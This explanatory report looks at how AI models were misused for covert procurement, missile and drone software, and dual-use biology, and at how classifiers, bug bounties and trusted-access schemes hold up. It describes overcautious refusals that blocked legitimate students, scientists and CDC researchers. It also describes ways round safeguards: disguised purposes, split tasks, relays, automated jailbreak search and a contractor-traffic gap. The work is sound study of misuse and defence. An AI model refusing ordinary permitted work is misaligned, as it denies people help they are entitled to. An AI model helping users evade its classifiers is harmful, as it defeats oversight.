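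*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. There would also be "strategic ambiguity", meaning that public policies and disclosures should not help a bad actor choose where to order. The drawback is that outsiders need some published results to judge whether screening works. Regulators who see the full results in confidence could do much of that assessment, and NIST's new testing role might develop in that direction.

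### A Russian procurement manager and his AI clerk

None of this would have caught the buyer in Anthropic's case, who wanted equipment rather than chemicals or DNA. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow and was working on four equipment purchases and one construction contract. Most of the goods had both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic believes the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry.

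Much of the work he gave Claude was ordinary office work. The model looked for suppliers in several countries, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and wrote specifications for formal government tenders. He also connected it to software agents that could operate a web browser. Together they collected prices from online marketplaces, found links for roughly 40 items per tender, merged spreadsheets and copied the results into his project-management tools. Anthropic says this completely automated work that would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of manual effort.

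The emails to suppliers were also written to hide who would end up with the goods. Claude explained how an existing grey-market supply chain worked and calculated what it would cost to buy through one. It then helped write briefings in Russian for the manager's director. The briefings named the European controls that applied, stated that these controls blocked direct supply, and openly described the purchasing plan as a way to evade them.

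The briefings are the clearest evidence against him, but there was other evidence too. For some orders he cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers. He also disguised his location to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic compared his stated purpose for each set of purchases with what its investigators thought was the real one, but for some orders they could not confirm that the customer had any link to the government or the defence industry.

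Anthropic banned the account, set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. The company doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account. If it was an explicit briefing, Anthropic learned less about catching buyers who don't reveal their purpose than if it was an odd pattern in routine purchases.

Anthropic says the individual requests seemed mundane, which is easy to believe. Purchasing departments routinely ask for quotes and look up suppliers, and a company may have good commercial reasons not to name its customer to a supplier. A classifier that assessed each message separately would have little evidence of wrongdoing, and if it blocked requests like these, it would mostly block honest businesses.

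The briefings that explained how a purchase would get around trade controls were suspicious even without context. They were mixed in with a much larger amount of routine work, some of which looked suspicious only when read alongside them. For example, an email that leaves out the end user looks like commercial discretion until one reads a briefing by the same person explaining why the end user has to stay hidden. Anthropic could make that connection because it could look at the whole account, but a more careful buyer might never have written the briefings with Claude.

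### Easier concealment or cheaper paperwork?

The manager seems to have known the important things before he asked. He knew which controls applied and that they ruled out a direct purchase, and the grey market he asked about already existed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude invented a new method of evasion. Claude mostly provided labour, working faster than a clerk could and in languages he may not have written well.

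Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making government surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). AI seems to have a similar effect on covert procurement, lowering its cost without changing who does it or why.

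But the distinction between paperwork and concealment is not very clear, because hiding a buyer is largely paperwork. Somebody has to write to suppliers, keep what each of them has been told consistent, and produce documents that look right in several languages. A model can make this work easier without adding any new method of concealment, and a buyer can then approach more suppliers or keep a deception going for longer. Fewer employees may also need to know about the scheme, so fewer could later talk about it.

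Using a model can also expose a covert buyer's plans to the model's provider. A clerk in Moscow would have kept the director's briefings in the office, where foreign investigators were unlikely to see them. By having Claude help write them, the manager gave an American company a written statement of his intentions. Covert buyers run this risk only when the provider can see what they are doing. Some will use open-weight models or reach commercial ones through relays, and then the provider sees much less.

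The present evidence suggests that AI mainly affects covert buying by making clerical work easier, which in turn makes some concealment easier. How much this helped the manager is unknown. Correspondence in the account described one order as already shipped, so he was doing more than drafting plans, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the goods reached the people who wanted them. Comparing the number of purchases his office completed before and after it began using Claude would measure uplift far better than counting the documents Claude produced.

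A lone attacker making two or three purchases has little paperwork to automate, so a chatbot would probably matter mainly if it told them something they didn't know about buying unnoticed. No public record shows whether that happened in Livelsberger's case.

### What sellers and AI companies can each see

A seller knows what the customer ordered, where it is going and who is paying. It can ask for documents, call the customer or refuse the order. A DNA supplier can also compare a request with the customer's field of research and earlier orders. The seller normally can't see the customer's dealings with other suppliers or what the customer says about the purchase in private.

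The AI company may see those things. In the Russian case, each supplier received a polite request for a quote, while Anthropic could read the requests to all of them and the briefings to the director. But Anthropic couldn't verify the manager's job title or tell from the chats alone which quotes had led to a sale. A supplier, a bank or a customs officer might have checked either point in minutes.

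The AI company and the sellers therefore each have part of the evidence, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much they could gain by combining it. Suppose that a million business customers use an AI model for purchasing, and that ten of them are buying for illegal weapons programmes. The AI company's detector catches 90% of the illegal buyers and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers, so it flags nine of the ten along with about 10,000 innocent customers. If sellers then run an equally accurate check on everyone flagged, using information the AI company doesn't have, about eight illegal buyers and 100 innocent customers remain. Investigators could look into that many customers, whereas 10,000 would be too many. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make mistakes about the same customers, such as new companies with few records.

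Sharing the information is hard because an AI company would have to disclose something about thousands of innocent customers to businesses that may supply or compete with them. It would be more natural for a public authority to combine the evidence. Sellers of some goods already have ways to report suspicious orders to authorities. Under the new American policy, reports of flagged DNA orders go to federal authorities. For a mandatory European system, RAND Europe proposes national contact points modelled on those for money laundering, dual-use goods and explosives, with Europol or a similar body analysing the suspicious orders.

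An AI company, by contrast, isn't a party to the sale and may see only that somebody is preparing one. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Its description of the Russian case doesn't mention warning any of the suppliers, who may still have had the manager's requests for quotes when Anthropic closed his account.

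## How do weapons programmes and dual-use researchers use models under cover?

The procurement manager in Moscow bought equipment for other people's projects. In four more of the operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, the users were developing weapons themselves and had Claude write software or technical documents. In five others, biologists used Claude for research that could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Most of these users hid their location, their purpose or both.

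Almost everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, which selected and interpreted them and withheld many details. Outsiders can't check its descriptions against the chat logs. Anthropic also uses the biology cases to argue for a kind of access programme that it is building itself. This conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing its account, which includes some embarrassing facts, such as help that its safeguards let through and users who came back soon after a ban. But the account is more reliable about what people typed than about who they were or what they meant to do with the answers.

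### Missile software in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen had the most ambitious of the weapons projects. It was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. Anthropic doesn't say whom the cell worked for. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area. McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (CNN) only that the case appears to point to them. The inference is reasonable, since few other groups there could run three missile programmes, but no published evidence ties the accounts to a Houthi unit.

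According to The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026), the Houthis get much of their weaponry, including ballistic missiles and drone components, through smuggling networks and sea routes. Software that engineers write on site doesn't have to get past navies, which can intercept shipments of missile parts. The cell would still have needed the physical parts, so better software would have solved only some of its supply problem.

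The software was for guidance, navigation and control, which means working out where a flying vehicle is, comparing that with where it should be and correcting the course. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code, while the humans assigned the tasks. A few people who understood rockets could therefore run a software project that would normally need a larger team.

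Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests it blocked or how important they were, so it's hard to judge how much the safeguards hindered the cell. Even blocking nine requests in ten would achieve little if the tenth contained the difficult part.

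The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. Nobody outside knows whether the software caused the failure. Anthropic says it could see little of the wider programme, and a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to its code. The other two projects look much less advanced. The cell's stated goal for the ballistic missile was a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, a figure several news reports repeated, but it had not achieved this.

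Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. By then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. The ban took away Claude's help with writing code, but the cell can still use the tools to test new code without firing a rocket.

### A freelance team's drone swarm

The Russia-based drone team, which Anthropic judged to be freelancers, took both civilian and military work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. It also found ties between the group and a regional university that has a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences.

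The team began the project in mid-May 2026. It wanted a swarm of small kamikaze drones for missions set in Ukraine. Claude Code wrote and tested most of the main components, including software to coordinate the drones, steer them to a target using their cameras and find enemy drone operators. The team also put a small language model on board to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base.

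The design let this onboard model select a target and order detonation without a human decision, and its target categories included "person". Many governments and campaigners have argued for years about whether anyone should build such weapons. A handful of contractors had started on one within weeks, using a commercial coding tool. Their work was still some way from a weapon. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that a swarm ever flew.

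Anthropic describes blocked requests in the Yemen case but mentions none in this one. One possible reason is that much of the software for a drone swarm resembles software for farm drones, delivery drones or student robotics, and a request to fix a coordination fault doesn't reveal what the drones will carry. The "person" category and the detonation command are much harder to explain innocently. Anthropic found the project through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. Claude had been saving its code directly into the team's project files, so the team presumably still has the code saved before the ban.

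Anthropic says that the users in all four development cases already had expertise in their weapons hardware and access to it. Two of the cases were in China. One user there produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude review each draft as a hostile expert. The other developed twelve versions of a suite of programs for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Like the procurement manager, these users had Claude speed up work they already knew how to do.

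Anthropic says that Claude shortened the torpedo project's timelines, but doesn't say by how much. Models will probably become more helpful to such projects, since they are making steady progress on simulated weapons-development tasks in Anthropic's tests.

### The five biology cases

Anthropic thought its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards on those models therefore mainly targeted novices who might try to recreate a known biological weapon. It can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it restricts a much wider range of biology on the most capable ones.

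The users in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that combination worrying enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the request.

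Anthropic later found Claude giving editorial help with the project's written results, and inferred that the scientists had continued the research beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers robustly guard the areas they cover. The classifiers stopped Claude from helping with the proposal, but they didn't stop the project or prevent Claude from later helping to edit its results.

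Another researcher was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. Studying its adaptation could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher had a credible institutional background and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of these exchanges were with Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work.

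Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. It covered data analysis, study ideas and editing for a plan still in its very early phases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, makes the work sound more advanced, describing the same scientist as having spent weeks trying to turn bird flu into a strain that spreads more easily between people. Anthropic was most worried about the scientist's laboratory, because the group probably had samples of the virus and was building the skills to alter it.

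Claude helped much more with a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. In about an hour, it drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Understanding the viral genes involved is equally useful for weakening a virus and for making one more dangerous. The classifier didn't block the work because Anthropic had not set it to stop this kind of research. Anthropic doesn't say whether the draft was good or whether anyone funded it. The laboratory had access to high-containment facilities, so its scientists could presumably have written an application themselves, only more slowly.

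The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for designing improved ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the system could also have produced paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned a varied set of toxins for a national research programme, and asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That request is the most suspicious detail in any of the five cases.

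Both toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, not to judge an expert's work on new molecules that could become drugs. When Anthropic banned these two researchers in May 2026, it cited its rule against using Claude from an unsupported region. The published account therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped the same research in a country where it sells Claude.

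### Why the request doesn't reveal the purpose

The five cases show that the text of a dual-use request gives a filter little evidence of the request's purpose. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may both need to know why one strain causes worse disease than another. They can ask in the same words, and the correct answer is the same for both.

Some people announce their purpose. *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay by Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against risky research, mentions a case Google described to the BBC, in which someone asked Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. A classifier can easily recognise such a request, but a person who makes it either doesn't know that companies look for this or doesn't care. A trained scientist in a secret programme would be very unlikely to write that way. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that nobody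 in these cases announced a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

Amateurs who reveal their intent still matter, because the novice safeguards are meant to stop unskilled people from getting a model's help. But a fall in openly malicious requests doesn't show that skilled people have stopped asking.

Experts who read about the five cases disagreed sharply. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic didn't go that far, and said it didn't know what the research was for. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*.

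Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens circulate naturally somewhere and threaten public health, he said, and military institutes also study diseases to protect their own troops. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of its funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Almost none of that appears in a chat log, and because Anthropic withheld the names, outside experts can't look it up.

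Wain-Hobson objects that the critics ignored the most telling fact, that the scientists hid who they were. He argues that conscientious researchers doing basic science don't behave like that. But a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't use it openly for any purpose. Another biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the scientists could have been legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

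Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of these scientists work for a weapons programme. All of the weapons scientists hide their location, and so do 95% of the others, because they have to. Learning that a scientist hid their location then raises the probability that they work for a weapons programme from 1% to just over 1%. Suppose also that half of the weapons scientists keep the names of their toxins vague in progress reports, compared with 5% of the others. Learning only that a scientist did this raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. Vague reports are therefore much stronger evidence than a hidden location, though on these numbers a scientist who writes them is still probably innocent.

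### Who the relays serve

In two of the five cases, the scientists reached Claude through a relay, a reseller that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide the customers' identities. The chikungunya request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to both civilian and military institutions. The orthopoxvirus application came through an account that appeared to belong to one user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

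These numbers show that scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve want American frontier models enough for resellers to make a business of supplying them. The platform's developers discussed academic researchers as customers who disliked Claude's refusals, and they arranged for other companies' models to take the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which models those were or whether they answered. If Claude refused, a scientist may therefore have received only a slightly worse answer from another model, or may have received no answer.

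Most of this demand is probably innocent. Anthropic says most of the research it found in a wider sweep of state-linked accounts was ordinary civilian science. A relay customer may not know which company's model they are using. McPhillips describes a user with suspected links to the Chinese military who thought he was using Kimi, a Chinese model, while its developer was passing his requests to Claude. Some scientists who reach Claude through a reseller may also have concealed nothing, which further weakens Wain-Hobson's argument.

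Relays are still a serious problem for the company because they make it hard to judge a user's work over time. A virologist's questions arrive mixed with those of a dozen strangers, so the company can't easily tell which messages come from the same person. If it bans the account, it cuts off all of them at once. Bans also don't last. Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists who used the platform continued to reach Claude.

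### Trusted access and the people it leaves out

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier can't allow all beneficial research while blocking all harmful research, because it can't detect intent. The company therefore wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted-access programmes, which restrict certain kinds of help to people whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked. Under these programmes, it also keeps records of what people do so that investigators can review them if something seems wrong.

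The main advantage of vetting users is that the company no longer has to guess a stranger's motives from a technical question. It can set a strict classifier for everyone and relax it for a known virologist at a known laboratory. Koblentz would judge a project mostly by facts about the scientist and the institution, which the company can collect on an application form. A vetted scientist also has a job and a reputation to lose. Weber wants governments and companies to go further and deny such models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

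The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have trusted-access programmes and monitor how accounts behave. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described a programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of its Mythos 5.1 model, and said the company expected to let scientists enrol soon. By November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, biomedical research organisations could apply for access to it. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that Google DeepMind will look to give the lab trusted access to Gemini and to specialised science models.

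Vetting can't catch people who are deceived about their own work. Most of the scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme would have passed an honest interview about their intentions. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's case was also affiliated with a credible institution. A company can verify where someone works much more easily than what their employer will do with the results. Trusted access makes misuse riskier for the user and easier to trace afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the research is peaceful.

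Some scientists already find that safeguards block harmless questions while allowing more sensitive ones. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a working researcher reports that test questions about the structure of DNA and a basic term in sequence analysis were refused. In the same week, Claude freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. The researcher says that things have improved since, though not steadily.

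An anonymous biologist objects more broadly in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that if every new model followed the rules Fable 5 had at launch, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a user with a history of interest in biology might have every question refused. The biologist also fears that companies' warnings will bring heavy regulation and delay new treatments. The essay is a polemic, and its example is the launch version of one model. Still, these problems are real, and they are hard to measure because nobody counts the experiments scientists abandon after a refusal.

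A trusted-access programme would help established researchers, but it could make things worse for everyone else. Once a company has an official route for biologists, it has less reason to fix a classifier that annoys people outside the programme. Students, small start-ups and scientists at poorly funded hospitals may find it much harder than a professor at a large university to fill in the forms and name a biosafety officer, and their questions are often mundane. Companies could reduce the damage by closing only the riskiest topics to the public and measuring how often they refuse ordinary biology.

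Scientists in unsupported countries may have no way to apply for access. If Weber's advice became policy, a Chinese or Russian researcher with a peaceful project couldn't get access however thorough the vetting. Weber would reply that outsiders can't reliably tell peaceful projects from military ones in those countries, and for the most dangerous work his concern is reasonable. But such an exclusion also covers people studying painkillers, and it gives them a reason to use relays or open-weight models, where their work is mixed with that of people hiding more harmful work.

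The records also create tension. Anthropic says that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models and that these secrets can be valuable to defenders, which might worry a legitimate scientist with unpublished results or a pending patent. Programmes could limit who may read the records and why, and applicants may care about those limits as much as about what the model can do.

Private companies also make these decisions largely by themselves. Wain-Hobson quotes an academic who told Science he was worried that a company like Anthropic could decide a type of research was too dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson has little sympathy because he thinks academics have policed their own field badly. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. But in a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, he warns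 that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report growing calls for the government to review new models itself. A public authority could also set common standards for who counts as a trusted scientist, so that a researcher turned down by one company would know why and could appeal. It could check institutions against intelligence that no company has. But access to an important scientific tool would then depend on a government's view of a researcher's country and employer, which can change with an election.

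## How well do safeguards hold against people who try to get round them?

Vetting scientists achieves little if people who fail the check, or never apply, can get the same help from the public version of a model. People trying to get round safeguards can disguise the purpose of a request to make it look legitimate, split a task so that no single piece looks dangerous, or move to a less guarded model, including one that runs on their own computer. Better refusals and classifiers help against disguised requests, but they help much less against split tasks and not at all against models the developer doesn't control.

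### Trained refusals

The most basic defence is to train the model to decline certain requests. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the first benchmark built specifically to measure how well this works for terrorism. Its testers wrote prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI, and varied whether the purpose was openly harmful, unstated or benign. They put the prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded almost 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. Each test was a single prompt in English and a single reply, with no jailbreaks and no second attempt after a refusal.

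They counted a reply as usable uplift only if it gave an attacker meaningful help beyond what a competent person could collect from web searches in about the same time. About a third of the responses met this standard. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a scorer who looked only at the opening would have marked these as safe.

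When the testers changed the stated purpose from harmful to benign but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A model can reasonably give more help to people with good reasons, but it can't check whether the stated reason is true.

The models also refused unevenly, turning down about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in the least protected categories. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. Developers also give terrorism uneven attention in their system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model and its safety tests. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found that one company's card lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, another's mentions it as a scenario for testers, and a third has no similar language. Neither company that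 mentions extremism defines it.

The headline figure of a third gives every model equal weight, whether it has few users or hundreds of millions, so it doesn't measure a typical user's chance of getting help. Two of the 27 models had had their refusals deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would lower the overall share by about five percentage points, assuming each model got the same number of prompts and every compliant reply counted as uplift. The benchmark also covered 26 kinds of misuse, so each model got only three or four prompts per kind. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any one model's result in one category.

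Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative minimum, because a real user can keep asking after the first reply. Tests by the technology company Cisco support this. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports success rates as high as 88%.

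But a single-prompt test also leaves out some defences, such as account monitoring, which might lead a company to ban a user after several alarming requests. The benchmark probably does understate the risk from a model with no safeguards beyond its training, but it could understate or overstate the risk from a commercial service with several layers of safeguards.

### How a classifier decides

Many jailbreaks against trained refusals are public, and Anthropic says some of them work on most current models that have no other protection. This is the main reason to add classifiers. In June 2026, an AI researcher got Claude Fable 5 to continue despite its refusals, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that doing so had not disabled its classifiers.

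To build a classifier, developers first write a set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for what to block and what to allow. They then create example conversations of both kinds and train the classifier to tell them apart. The trained classifier scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage safeguard that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about CBRN weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. It gives a score after each token, which is a word or part of a word. The system averages the recent scores so that one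 alarming word doesn't stop a harmless reply.

If the average exceeds a first threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, where a small language model reads the request and the reply so far and scores them. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the small model. If the combined score exceeds a second threshold, the system blocks the reply, even if it is only half written.

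Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged therefore passed the closer check. An oversensitive probe is acceptable because its false alarms use some computing time but don't interrupt the user.

Checking the request and reply together also makes the system harder to fool. Anthropic's previous classifiers checked them separately, so they could miss a harmful reply that looked harmless on its own. In tests, the change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks.

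### How hard classifiers are to beat

Anthropic measures the robustness of its systems by paying people to attack them. Participants in its bug bounty get free access to a guarded model and try to make it answer eight questions about biological weapons that the classifiers should block. They earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on all or most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

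Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get round the two-stage system in about 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. Testers had found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of classifiers.

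This apparent improvement of almost fourfold rests on one success, which is very little evidence. At the old rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The people and their methods also varied between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had already found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

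The hours people spend trying to break a safeguard have since become a less reassuring measure of its strength, because the search for jailbreaks can be automated. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built a system that does this and compared it with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

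Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do. An outsider who built one would have more trouble using it, because thousands of failed attempts could get their accounts banned, a risk that bounty participants don't face. Still, a classifier that withstands 1,700 hours of human testing might not last long against a well-resourced group with similar tools and a steady supply of accounts.

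A successful jailbreak often makes the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of correct answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that reduces accuracy, or stops working after a few days, would be much less useful to them.

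That argument is weaker for conventional attacks. Someone who already owns a firearm may want only one or two answers, which may not require much skill from the model, so a brief jailbreak could be enough. The best-tested classifiers therefore guard against the projects that are hardest to complete with a jailbreak, while the attackers in the known plots mostly wanted simpler help.

### Repairs and exemptions

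Since developers don't expect to stop every jailbreak, they also try to repair weaknesses quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks that its bounty participants and outside testers had reported, though the repairs had taken longer than it hoped. It knew of no public universal jailbreak that worked against its upgraded classifiers.

A faster repair came in June. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

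The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new one. The fix also made the model block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic considered the original jailbreak minor because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities without it.

The dispute showed that governments and companies had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for cybersecurity. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If existing tools can already do the same thing, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. A similar scale for weapons would help readers interpret tests like Cisco's, since a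 success rate alone doesn't show how much an answer would help an attacker.

Some users are exempt from the classifiers, so an attacker could try to pass the vetting for an exemption or steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic checks exempt users by hand. In February it said that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users had them, not counting US government staff with security clearances. Anthropic now grants exemptions to individuals rather than companies, which leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, and it searches online for leaked credentials.

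A company can also leave a gap in its safeguards by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, leaving 133 million exchanges unscreened by them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The risk was probably lower than if the same number of exchanges had come from the public, because a company knows more about its contractors. But tests of a classifier's strength are irrelevant to traffic that never passes through it, and companies rarely publish what share of their traffic their classifiers cover.

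### What a stricter threshold costs

Setting a classifier to block exchanges at a lower score stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them. Better training can reduce both the number of harmful requests missed and the number of harmless ones blocked.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a person who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

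Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a safety margin so wide that almost all biology was blocked. Users who asked about biology got an answer from a less capable model. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update cut switches to the less capable model by about 85%. By the company's revised standard, then, most of the biology requests it had blocked were acceptable. The update helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers, because the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

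Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the errors, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate of the CBRN classifier on Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. If users of a popular service had 100 million exchanges a day, even the 0.05% rate would mean 50,000 blocks, most of them probably mistakes because so few people are trying to build weapons.

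Researchers can measure wrongful refusals directly only with requests they know are legitimate. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) used 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The model refused 12.2% of them outright. It refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure, but none of the requests about analysing activity logs, which sound less like attacks. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained words associated with hacking, even when the students explained that they were defenders.

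In Campbell's results, honest explanations often didn't help the students, while in Tech Against Terrorism's, a benign explanation often worked for testers asking for dangerous help. In both cases, the model had to judge from wording because it couldn't verify who was asking or why. Stricter refusals would have stopped more of the testers but also turned away more of the students.

Wrongful blocks can also do harm in an emergency. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Trusted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1, can exempt researchers from these blocks, but only those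 the company has already vetted.

### Why divided tasks get through

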